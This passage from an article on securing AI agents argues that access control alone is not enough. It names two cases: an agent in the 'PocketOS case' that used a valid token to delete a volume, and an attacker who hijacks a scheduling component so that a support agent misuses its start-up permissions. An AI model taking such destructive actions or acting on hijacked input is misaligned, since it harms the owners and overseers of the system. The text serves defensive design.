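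Much of this is ordinary access control. Baracaldo explains that access-control systems have long separated the component that intercepts a request from the one that decides on it, and a policy gate can use the same design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend managing AI security within existing cyber security frameworks. A company that already limits permissions carefully and keeps its backups in a separate account has less work to do.

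They also caution that arrangements designed for people don't always suit agents. In one of their examples, a support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent uses those permissions to reach sensitive account functions. The system should have checked permissions on each request.

Access control mainly determines whether someone may perform an action, and the agent in the PocketOS case held a valid token that permitted the deletion. A process engineer following industrial practice would also have asked whether the volume was in use, what state the deletion would leave the system in, how often the safeguard would fail and when somebody last tested it. An access-control product may be able to enforce the answers, but somebody has to ask those questions before writing the policy.
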